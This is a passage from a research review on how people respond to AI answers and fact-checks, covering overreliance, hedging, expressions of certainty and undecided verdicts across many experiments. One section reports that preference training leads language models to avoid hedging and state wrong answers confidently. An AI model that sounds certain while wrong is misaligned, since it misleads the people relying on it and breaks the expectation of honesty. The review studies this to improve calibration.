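| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI's answers must have led some participants to give up answers that they knew or could have guessed. Among unpaid participants in study 4, 38% of answers were wrong without AI and 92% were wrong with it. Of this 53-point difference, 33 points came from fewer "I don't know" answers and 20 from fewer correct ones.

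The 7% accuracy in that group is about what someone would score by copying whatever the AI wrote. The researchers describe all 18 stored answers as incorrect, but their marking scheme accepts one of them, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green. Another answer says a football team's uniforms are white with dark blue trim. The real ones are white and red, but the scheme accepts "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore score 6% or 11%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the uniform answer.

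### Confidence without accuracy

After each question in study 2, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Among paid participants, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

Without AI or payment, people were 29.6% confident on average and got 27.6% of questions right. With AI, they were about 76% confident and got 10% right. The AI's answers therefore widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 2 percentage points to about 66. The close match without AI doesn't prove that people were well calibrated, because they could have been overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

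Based on the averages in study 2, a paid participant would lose about 7 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

### Payment and unrequested advice

Marcoccia and colleagues expected payment to make people say "I don't know" more often, and expected AI advice to weaken this effect. In study 2, payment made no significant difference to how often people declined, with or without AI. The researchers thought participants might have forgotten about the money, so they repeated the payment rule with every question in study 3. Payment then raised the "I don't know" rate by about nine points without AI and six points with it. Contrary to the prediction, AI advice did not significantly weaken the effect of payment in study 3 or in the other studies.

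Payment had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. In study 2, unpaid participants asked for its answer on 5.4 of the six questions, compared with 4.9 for paid ones. In study 3, the figures were 5.3 and 4.5. Paid participants with AI also got more answers right in all three studies.

Payment doubled accuracy in study 4, from 7% to 14%. Everyone in that study saw the AI's answer, so asking less often cannot explain the improvement, and some people must have rejected the advice. They may have thought harder or looked up the answer elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. Paid participants with AI were still right only about half as often as paid participants without AI.

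Study 4 matters for search engines, which show AI summaries to people who have not asked for them. Unrequested answers reduced "I don't know" responses about as much as requested ones. However, unpaid participants in study 3 had asked for the AI's answer 88% of the time, so showing it automatically did not greatly change what people saw. The results might differ for people who would rather avoid AI but now see its answers above their search results.

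### Why people stopped saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that after reading a fluent answer, people set a lower threshold for how much they must know before responding. The threshold may instead stay the same while the advice pushes people's confidence above it. For example, someone who answers only when they feel at least 60% sure would stop saying "I don't know" if the AI raised their confidence from 30% to 76%, even though they were as cautious as before.

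The payment rule in study 2 fits this second explanation. Gains and losses were equal, so answering made sense for anyone who thought they had a better than even chance of being right. Paid participants with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering made sense by their own estimate, and their mistake was to believe the AI. To show that the threshold for answering had moved, researchers would need to find that people with AI declined to answer less often than equally confident people without it.

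Believing the AI was also more reasonable than its error rate suggests. Participants never learned which model they were using. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one, about the car a character drives, but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to those models would have had some reason to expect a correct answer. The study had no group with a reliable AI, so it is unclear whether "I don't know" would have become just as rare with one.

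They also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a website. They contrast their results with earlier research on human advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. But that research concerns answers that people can average, such as numbers. There is no answer a third of the way from "cat" to "falcon", so the comparison does not show that people defer more to AI than to other advisers.

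The experiments are good evidence that people will follow a bad adviser over their own knowledge. They are weaker evidence about fact-checks, because readers usually have more information for judging a headline than for answering a question about a cartoon turtle. Danry and colleagues likewise found that wrong verdicts given without reasons changed beliefs about trivia more than beliefs about news.

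Still, the "I don't know" rate can reveal when people go from having no opinion to having a mistaken one, which most fact-checking experiments miss. For example, a parent may have no opinion on whether the headline about free school lunches is true, then believe it is false because an AI wrongly said so. An experiment that accepts only "yes" or "no" would have forced the parent to guess before seeing the AI's answer, and could record no change.

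### Cognitive surrender

In the closest comparison, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, adapted from the cognitive reflection test. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult an AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others, so each person with access could see both correct and incorrect answers.

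Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first of three experiments, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Cohen's *h*, a standardised measure of the gap between two proportions, was 0.81 for the difference between right and wrong AI answers, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even when it had misled them.

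If the chatbot answers a share *a* of questions correctly, access to it changes accuracy by 25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) points. This is positive when *a* is above 37.5%, so even a mediocre chatbot would have improved the average score. On the film questions, *a* is close to zero, so people have nothing to gain from the AI.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands a specific task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps control of the rest. The main evidence is which answers people gave, which doesn't directly show how they thought. A person who checked the chatbot's reasoning and missed the error would get the same score as one who copied the answer without checking it.

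The results are more troubling because participants could have worked out the answers to these problems themselves, which they could not do for the colour of a turtle. The pattern persisted under time pressure in the second experiment, and with payment and feedback on every problem in the third. Similarly, payment in the film experiments helped people resist wrong advice, but most of the advice's effect remained.

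People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to. Danry and colleagues found no clear protection among reflective people reading news headlines. Careful thinking may help more with a logic puzzle, which contains everything needed to solve it, than with a headline about an event the reader has never heard of.

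### A more conversational health assistant

In the film experiments, all the AI advice was written in the same smooth, plain style. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar varied the style and kept the false claims the same, in an experiment with 477 US adults and a fictional health assistant called Aida. Participants believed they were testing a new product, but the replies were scripted and contained deliberate falsehoods. One was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

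The more conversational version of Aida greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The other version did none of this. Both showed the false claims on the screen for about eight seconds, according to a report in the newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026).

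People trusted the more conversational version of Aida more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. In a questionnaire, participants who had chatted with the conversational version held this assumption less strongly, and this was associated with greater trust. The conversational style made false advice more credible by making Aida seem less like a machine. It did not make people think of Aida as more accurate or objective, Век reports.

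The effect of style on trust is better established than the explanation for it, because the researchers assigned the two versions at random. They did not randomly assign people's assumptions about machines, so the explanation depends on a correlation. Something else about the chat, such as how much people enjoyed it, could have changed both their view of machines and their trust in Aida. An earlier conference summary of Liao and Sundar's experiment, with the same 477 participants, instead attributed the extra trust to social presence, the feeling of dealing with another social being. Both explanations could be true, since an assistant that seems more like a person also seems less like a machine, but the experiment can't show which one matters.

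It also can't show which feature of the chat raised trust, because the greetings, small talk, memory and typing effect all changed together. This matters for designers because a fact-checking chatbot could easily do without small talk, but would be less useful if it forgot the user's earlier questions.

The assistant's health claims were also all false. If a conversational style raised trust in true advice by the same amount, discernment would stay the same, and the style would be harmful only when the chatbot was wrong. A version of the experiment with both true and false advice could test this.

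### Does a way to check the advice help?

Liao and Sundar also randomly assigned participants to one of four arrangements for checking Aida's claims:

- One group had no way to check them.
- Another saw a cue about checking but had no working tool.
- A third had to click a button that checked the information before they could continue.
- The fourth could click the button or skip it.

The cue alone made almost no difference to trust. People who used the button found the information less credible, and lower credibility was associated with lower trust in Aida. In the group that had a choice, 61 of 122 people clicked the button.

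The group that had to check provides the best evidence that checking helps, because everyone in it used the tool. The people in the optional group who clicked may already have been more suspicious. Half the optional group skipped the check, so a button like this would leave many users with the original false advice. The share who skip it could be higher in practice, since people in an experiment have little else to do.

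However, every claim the tool checked was false, so one that cast doubt on every claim would have done just as well.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 participants rated the accuracy of true AI-written content and of versions with minor or major hallucinations, which are details the AI had made up. A warning about hallucinations lowered the ratings of both kinds of false content and had no significant effect on the ratings of true content. It also led people to "dislike" more items, but hardly changed how many they "liked" or shared.

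This is a better result than the general scepticism that Hoes and colleagues found after warnings about misinformation, and it differs from the failure of Liao and Sundar's cue. Differences in the wording and prominence of the warnings, or in the falsehoods themselves, could explain this. A warning only helps people who can then spot the error, and that depends on what they know about the subject and how long they have to look.

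### Warmth

A chatbot can also be warm without being especially talkative. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, and many checked its answers against other sources. A warm style did not affect whether they checked and had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if its style was warm.

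Only seven participants mentioned warmth when they described how they reached their answers. The paper concludes that warmth influenced people without their noticing, by nudging them towards the chatbot when their sources disagreed. The small number of mentions is only weak evidence for this, because people often leave out influences they are aware of.

It is also unclear whether warmth does more harm than good. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. The increase was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but this does not show that the two increases differed. If warmth makes people agree slightly more with everything, its effect on accuracy depends on how often the chatbot is right. That would also help explain why the paper found no significant effect on accuracy overall.

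### Ease of reading, or more information?

Marcoccia and colleagues favour another explanation for why people accept wrong answers. Smooth, coherent text is easy to read, and readers may take that ease as a sign that the writer knows the subject. The researchers use the word "epistemia" for accepting AI output because it sounds plausible, without verifying it. Shaw and Nave make a similar argument, and add that awkward or surprising answers may prompt people to think again.

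Neither pair of results tests this idea directly. Marcoccia and colleagues compared fluent wrong answers with no answers, and Shaw and Nave compared right answers with wrong ones. A direct test would present the same false content in both smooth and clumsy prose. A chatbot that is wrong about the school lunches might write, "This is false. The state budget pays for the lunches until next June." The clumsy version might be, "False, this is. Until June next, for the lunches the budget of the state pays." Both give the same verdict and reason with the same stated confidence. If people believed the smooth version more, ease of reading would be the likely cause. To check this explanation, researchers would also have to ask how easy each version was to read and how competent its writer seemed.

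Even that experiment would leave out much of what makes chatbots persuasive. Costello and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI systems change minds mainly because they can present a lot of relevant evidence clearly. On this account, the wrong film answers were convincing partly because of their detail. One claimed that a character drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and that the car reflects her "practical and resourceful nature". The sentence reads smoothly, but the model, year and interpretation could also make it seem that the AI had information about the film.

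In Wang's (2026) *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, US adults used ChatGPT to check statements about climate change and rated how credible they found the statements and the replies. Replies with a more positive tone and richer content were associated with higher credibility ratings, but differences between people mattered more. Ratings were higher among those who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were younger or already knew ChatGPT.

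These are correlations, because ChatGPT generated its own wording in each conversation. It may have written longer and more positive replies about well-supported claims, and people may have found those replies credible because of the evidence in them. Someone who accepts climate science may also ask different questions from someone who doesn't, and so get friendlier answers.

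## How readers respond to hedges and expressions of certainty

When an AI system opens an answer with "I'm not sure, but", people check it more often and are less likely to follow its mistakes, but they also give less weight to its correct answers. Leaving out words like "definitely" does not make readers more careful, because they treat "This is false" much like "I'm certain this is false". Most of the evidence comes from trivia and medical questions, but at least one experiment has varied the certainty of fact-checks without changing their conclusions.

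### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. Participants could search the internet. One group had no AI, and the other three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right about four questions and wrong about four.

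Unhedged answers began with "Yes" or "No". In one group, half of the answers began instead with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

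| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI, no hedges | 81% | 3.95 | 64% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 78% | 3.80 | 68% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 75% | 3.66 | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | – | 74% |

The 58% in the last row is how often people reached the AI's answer without seeing it. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in its answers and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. All three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but none were significant.

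In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
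| Impersonal group: answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the AI was wrong and never hedged, 67% of people's final answers were wrong, compared with 35% among people without AI. When the AI hedged its wrong answer, 48% of final answers were wrong if the hedge was in the first person and 52% if it was impersonal. Hedging therefore removed roughly half of the increase in wrong final answers.

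Hedges helped even though they appeared on both right and wrong answers, seemingly because they made people check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Checking helped because the AI was right only half the time, while people who worked without it were right 74% of the time.

With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could lower people's accuracy overall. A first-person hedge lowered their accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, a first-person hedge changes accuracy by an average of 8.4(1 − *p*) − 3.0*p* points, so it helps only when *p* is below about 74%. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 57%. If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, a first-person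 hedge on every answer would lower their accuracy by about two points.

### "I'm not sure" or "It's not clear"?

Kim and colleagues compared first-person and impersonal hedges because earlier marketing research by Oba and Berger had found that hedges such as "I feel like" persuade people more than ones such as "It feels like". In the medical experiment, the first-person hedge seemed to make the AI less persuasive. Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person language engages people more, which strengthens a warning just as it would strengthen a recommendation. For the same reason, they advise caution with first-person expressions of confidence.

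It is not clear that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Only the first-person hedge differed significantly from no hedge, but the two hedges did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. On individual answers, agreement was 14 points lower when the answer carried the impersonal hedge, compared with 6 points lower for the first-person hedge.

The first-person group's advantage came partly from answers without hedges. When such an answer was wrong, 43.6% of the first-person group still got the question right, compared with about 33% of the other two AI groups. First-person hedges may therefore have made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal hedges may have affected only the answers they appeared in.

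Two other results fit this explanation. Participants' willingness to use the system averaged 2.91 out of 5 in the first-person group, significantly lower than the 3.36 in the impersonal group and the 3.25 in the group without hedges. When participants explained why the AI expressed doubt, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a difficult question.

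A chatbot checking a claim about free school lunches could use the two hedges for different situations. If the state has not yet published its budget, "It's unclear, but this seems false" fairly describes the evidence. If the budget is public but the chatbot could not open it, "I'm not sure, but this seems false" is more accurate and gives the reader a better reason to check the budget.

### From "I'm not sure" to "I'm certain"

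Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a much wider range of phrases. Their 25 participants played a trivia game with an AI character called Marvin, answering 106 questions about little-known capital cities. For each question, they saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose either to rely on his answer or to look it up later.

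| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---:|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It could be" | 8% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These effects are far larger than those in the medical experiment, where people still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Much of the difference comes from the task. In the trivia game, participants had only Marvin's opening words to judge by, and they could look up the answer later without penalty. Kim and colleagues' participants saw a full answer with reasons and links, and someone who checked it could still agree with it. The trivia game shows how people interpret the words, while the medical experiment is a better guide to how much the words matter in a complete answer.

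The percentages for single phrases are also rough, since each participant accounts for four percentage points. "I'm pretty certain it's" scored 80% and "I'm pretty sure it's" scored 52%, while "It is likely it's" scored 68% and "It is probable it's" scored 24%. Some of these gaps may be due to chance or to the awkward grammar.

People also disagree about phrases in the middle of the scale. When Marvin began with "I think it's", 11 people relied on the answer and 14 did not. Even a single reader may not have an exact figure in mind. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to give the lowest and highest confidence that an AI's wording could imply. English speakers' ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average. If a fact-checker writes "probably false" to mean 70%, its readers may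 not understand it that way.

### Plain statements are not neutral

Zhou and colleagues also included plain statements, such as "The answer is...". People relied on these 86% of the time, compared with 89% for strengtheners and about 10% for hedges. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou used a similar task with bilingual participants. They report that participants relied on plain statements even more than on strengtheners, as in an earlier experiment they cite.

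The two studies disagree slightly about the order, but in both, plain statements were much closer to strengtheners than to hedges. This makes sense if readers apply the habits of ordinary conversation. Someone who knows the time says "It's four o'clock." Adding "I'm certain" suggests there was some reason to doubt it.

Removing "definitely" from "This is definitely false" therefore does not make the verdict cautious. If the chatbot has found only one old article about school lunches, "This is false" still gives the parent no reason to check. Zhou and colleagues recommend that AI systems hedge without being asked and state answers plainly only when they are confident.

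### The same fact-check at three levels of certainty

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of certainty in fact-checks. Their 304 US participants each rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response to each one. For factual claims, 0 meant certainly false and 100 certainly true.

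The researchers used a language model to write six versions of the response to each factual claim, combining three levels of certainty with two levels of detail. All six gave the same conclusion. One hedged response to a claim about the location of the 2016 Summer Olympics was "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil", with an encyclopedia as its source. The middle versions were plain statements, and the strongly worded ones used words such as "Undoubtedly". The responses answered a question about the claim without calling it true or false, so participants had to work out the verdict themselves.

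The table shows how far people moved towards the AI's position on average, with factual claims and opinions combined.

| Wording | Average movement towards the AI (points) | Moved away from the AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 | 17.6% |
| Strongly worded | 13.2 | 17.5% |

Hedged responses shifted people's beliefs about a third less than plain ones, a statistically significant difference. They also led more people to move in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues report that 45.1% of strongly worded responses had this effect, but the number of cases they list works out to about 17.5%.

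People misread the AI's position in about 10% of cases, whatever the wording, so the hedges did not make it harder to understand. People seem to have recognised what the AI had concluded but given it less weight when it was hedged.

Plain responses changed beliefs the most, although Wu and colleagues had predicted that more confident wording would always have a larger effect. Plain responses were also significantly more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, for example from "true" to "false", while strongly worded responses were not. The researchers suggest that sounding too sure puts people off. The difference between plain and strong wording is less certain than the effect of hedging, because they compared each with hedged wording but not with each other. In their regression, plain responses moved beliefs about 2.4 points more than strongly worded ones, which is only around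 twice the likely standard error of that difference.

Wu and colleagues describe the plain responses as having "medium confidence" and conclude that a moderately confident tone persuades people most. But they defined this level as having neither hedges nor strengtheners, and Zhou and colleagues found that people read such statements as confident. Definitions also vary between studies. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for example, treats words such as "likely" and "suggests" as neutral. Wu and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence that "This is likely false" would persuade people more than "This is false".

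The AI was also right about every factual claim, so hedging could only reduce the benefit of its responses. The proportion of people on the correct side rose from 63% to 80% after they read the responses, and more hedging would presumably have made this rise smaller. The experiment measures how much hedging weakens a correct fact-check, but not how much it protects people from an incorrect one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that hedging does protect people, though their questions were medical.

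Percentages may affect readers in a similar way, judging by the certainty scores that Warren and colleagues showed beside their verdicts.

### Hedges that appear on the right answers and the wrong ones

Hedges are most useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to an AI partner's wrong messages. People accepted 34% of these messages, compared with 59% without hedges. Acceptance of correct messages fell from 79% to 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

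A real AI system cannot identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. In another version of the experiment, the AI hedged when its calculations showed high uncertainty, which put hedges on 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 points for the wrong messages and by 18 for correct messages, and neither change was statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect, but it gave no sign that these hedges helped people tell correct messages from wrong ones.

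People can learn quickly from reliable hedges. Zhou and colleagues ran a longer version of the Marvin game, with 50 rounds and feedback after each one. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin used strengtheners only for correct answers and hedges only for wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

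In another group of 25 players, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on these answers 73% of the time. Marvin's wording was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds, but players made the right choice in only 86% of them. A third group saw five correct answers with hedges instead. These players did worse at first, but made the right choice 98% of the time once the wording became reliable.

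Confident mistakes therefore did more lasting damage than unnecessary hedges. Some of the players' later caution was reasonable, since they could not know that the mistakes had stopped. Less reasonably, they began to rely on hedged answers more often than people in the original game did (9% against 3%), although every hedged answer in their version was wrong. Seeing strengtheners fail seems to have made hedges less meaningful to players too.

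Marking uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing uncertainty. Cues on individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. Showing uncertainty about relationships within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They may have treated the AI's account of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

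### Why models seldom express doubt

Readers can respond to hedges only if AI systems use them. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, on multiple-choice questions. Unprompted, the models expressed confidence or doubt in only 5% of answers. When asked to include such an expression, most models expressed certainty more often than they hedged, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. These models are now obsolete, and the error rate does not apply to current ones.

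Zhou and colleagues attribute the lack of hedges to training, an explanation that may have held up longer. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers often train it further on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject hedged answers, the language model learns to avoid hedging.

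The researchers found that models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more hedges than strengtheners (expressions of certainty) before preference training, and that the reverse was true afterward. They then gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, with replies that opened in different ways. On average, it scored plain statements 4.03, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86.

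In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of preferred ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). People therefore preferred plain answers, with a mild bias against hedges and no preference for expressions of certainty. This fits the models' tendency to produce mostly plain statements.

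The comparisons alone are weak evidence that people dislike hedging. The difference is small, and people may have rejected some hedged texts because the texts were less informative or more often wrong. The reward model's scores are better evidence because the questions stayed the same while the wording changed. But the scores came from a single open-source reward model, and companies such as OpenAI use their own.

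More recent work suggests that the problem persists but that training is not the only cause. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models tended to sound helpful and decisive and rarely hedged. Terranova and colleagues measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Training models to follow instructions worsened the calibration of their internal probabilities but improved the calibration of the confidence they expressed in words or numbers.

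Even so, the internal probabilities remained the best guide to accuracy. Hedges and other verbal expressions were less well calibrated, and percentages stated by the model were the worst. Models' wording could therefore be improved to give readers more of the information about reliability that the internal probabilities contain.

### Confident errors in five languages

Rathi and colleagues tested whether AI systems are also overconfident in languages other than English. They asked GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and told them to include an expression of confidence or doubt. Native or advanced speakers rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases.

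The researchers then ran a version of the Marvin game with 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening words of an AI reply. Testing the same people in both languages removes differences between groups, such as Japanese and American participants. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it.

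| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Reliance on strong wording | Estimated overreliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |
| Mandarin | 18% | – | – |

The last column is the product of the two before it and estimates how often someone who sees a strongly worded answer would rely on a wrong one. This risk is about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. But GPT-4o used strong wording less in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were hedges, so the languages could rank differently if all answers were counted.

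The error rates date from 2024 and early 2025 and are hard to compare across languages. GPT-4o followed the instruction to express confidence or doubt in 89% of its French answers, but in only 29% of its English ones and 23% of its Mandarin ones. Rathi and colleagues excluded the rest, so the English and Mandarin rates cover a small and possibly unusual part of the model's answers. Strong wording was also a weak sign that an answer was correct. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right about 89% of the time, compared with 81% for English questions in a separate test of its general accuracy.

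### Why Japanese hedges protect less

GPT-4o's frequent hedging in Japanese did not necessarily give readers more protection from its mistakes, because the bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues attribute this to how common hedges are in ordinary Japanese, where speakers often use them to avoid sounding too assertive. Readers who are used to seeing "I think" attached to things the writer knows well have little reason to take it as a warning.

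The choice of phrases may account for part of the difference. The researchers took the phrases for each language from GPT-4o's answers, so the Japanese hedges were not translations of the English ones. Common Japanese hedges included *da to omou*, roughly "I think it's", while common English ones included "It could be" and "It might be". In Zhou and colleagues' English experiment, participants relied on "I think it's" 44% of the time and on "It could be" only 8% of the time. However, participants also relied more on moderate and strong wording in Japanese, which a mismatch between hedges cannot explain.

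Terranova and colleagues' results do not clearly support the explanation either. If Japanese readers discount hedges, they might be expected to see more confidence in them than other readers do. But Italian and Hindi speakers saw the most confidence in the weakest phrases, while Japanese speakers saw the least in the strongest ones. Participants judged how confident the AI seemed, not whether to rely on it, and someone can recognise that a hedge expresses doubt and still follow the answer. The study also had only seven to ten participants with usable data per language, so a few unusual people could have affected the comparison.

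French and German readers responded to hedges much as English readers did, but relied somewhat less on plain statements. A fact-checker that works in several languages would therefore need to test its wording in each one. "I'm not sure, but this seems false" might lead an English reader to check the claim, while a literal translation might give a Japanese reader no particular reason to doubt the answer.

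## Verdicts of "unproven" and "not enough evidence"

An undecided verdict, unlike a hedged one, favours neither answer. Yet in an experiment with 11,145 young adults, the message "Lack of Evidence" lowered belief in a claim about as much as "Mostly False" did, while "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" made no clear difference. Two experiments with undecided AI verdicts had opposite results. The reason is unclear, and it is harder to work out because a word like "unverifiable" can mean several things.

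### Ten unproven claims

In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, Park, Park and colleagues (2021) used ten claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated "unproven". These included claims that Marilyn Monroe had an IQ of 168, that vegetarians live longer than meat-eaters and that coffee repels mosquitoes. The participants were US adults born between 1982 and 1999. Each rated one claim from −2 ("definitely false") to 2 ("definitely true"), saw a fact-check message and rated the claim again.

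The researchers chose the messages at random and told participants only at the end that the fact-checks were invented. A control group saw no message. Two groups saw "Mostly True" or "Mostly False", and three saw undecided messages, which came with charts to explain the differences between them:

- "Mixed Evidence" meant that fact-checkers' judgments covered the full range from definitely true to definitely false.
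- "Divided Evidence" meant that fact-checkers split sharply between the two ends of the range.
- "Lack of Evidence" meant that there was not enough information to judge.

Average belief was 0.21 points lower after "Lack of Evidence" than in the control group, a statistically significant difference. It was close to the average after "Mostly False". After the other two undecided messages, average belief was about the same as in the control group.

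The 0.21-point difference is only about a twentieth of the scale. Many participants had little room to move down, since 53% leaned towards "false" at the start and only 27% towards "true", according to the web version of *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*. Everyone, including the control group, had also seen the claim described as unproven in the survey's title, "True or False? Rate an Unproven Claim". The experiment therefore measured what "Lack of Evidence" added to a similar message.

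Park and colleagues report the same pattern among liberals (0.18 points), moderates (0.25) and conservatives (0.28), and suggest that conservatives may react more strongly. The evidence for this difference is weak. The three estimates are close together, and the one for liberals was not statistically significant.

Nobody knew which of the ten claims were true, so the results cannot show whether "Lack of Evidence" made people's beliefs more accurate.

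### Avoiding uncertainty, or drawing a conclusion?

Park and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing risk, where a person can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where the person lacks the information to do so. If fact-checkers split evenly between true and false, for example, choosing either answer is risky, but the person knows how risky. The researchers expected people to avoid both risk and uncertainty by rejecting the claim. Only "Lack of Evidence" lowered belief, so the researchers concluded that people were avoiding uncertainty and not risk.

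This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not measure how uncertain participants felt. Participants may instead have reasoned that if a claim were true, fact-checkers would probably have found some evidence for it.

Suppose fact-checkers look into 100 claims, half of them true, and never find support for a false one. If they search thoroughly and find evidence for 40 of the 50 true claims, 60 claims are left without evidence, and ten of those are true. A reader who sees "Lack of Evidence" should then put the chance that the claim is true at one in six. If they search briefly and find evidence for five true claims, 95 are left, and 45 of those are true. The same message should then lower the reader's estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.

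An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling people how thorough the search for evidence was. If people are inferring from the missing evidence that the claim is false, a thorough search should lower belief more than a brief one. If they are avoiding uncertainty, a brief search should lower belief at least as much, because it leaves more unknown.

### Undecided verdicts from AI

In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, undecided replies from ChatGPT raised belief in false headlines by about nine percentage points. When He and colleagues tested web-searching chatbots, "unverifiable" verdicts lowered average trust by 0.49 to 0.66 points in three of four comparisons and raised it by 0.19 points in the other. Not all of these changes were statistically significant.

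| | Park and colleagues | DeVerna and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided message | "Lack of Evidence", with a chart | A paragraph without a label | "Unverifiable", with reasons and sources |
| Claims | Unproven rumours | True news and mostly satirical false stories | True and false political news |
| Firm verdicts on other claims | None | 22 "false", 3 "true" | Mostly "True" or "False" |
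| Outcome | Belief, five-point scale | Belief, yes or no | Trust, five-point scale |

DeVerna and colleagues note that their result conflicts with Park and colleagues' result, and leave the explanation to future research. Chance may partly explain the conflict, because ChatGPT was undecided about only two false headlines. The experiments also differ in at least four ways that could contribute.

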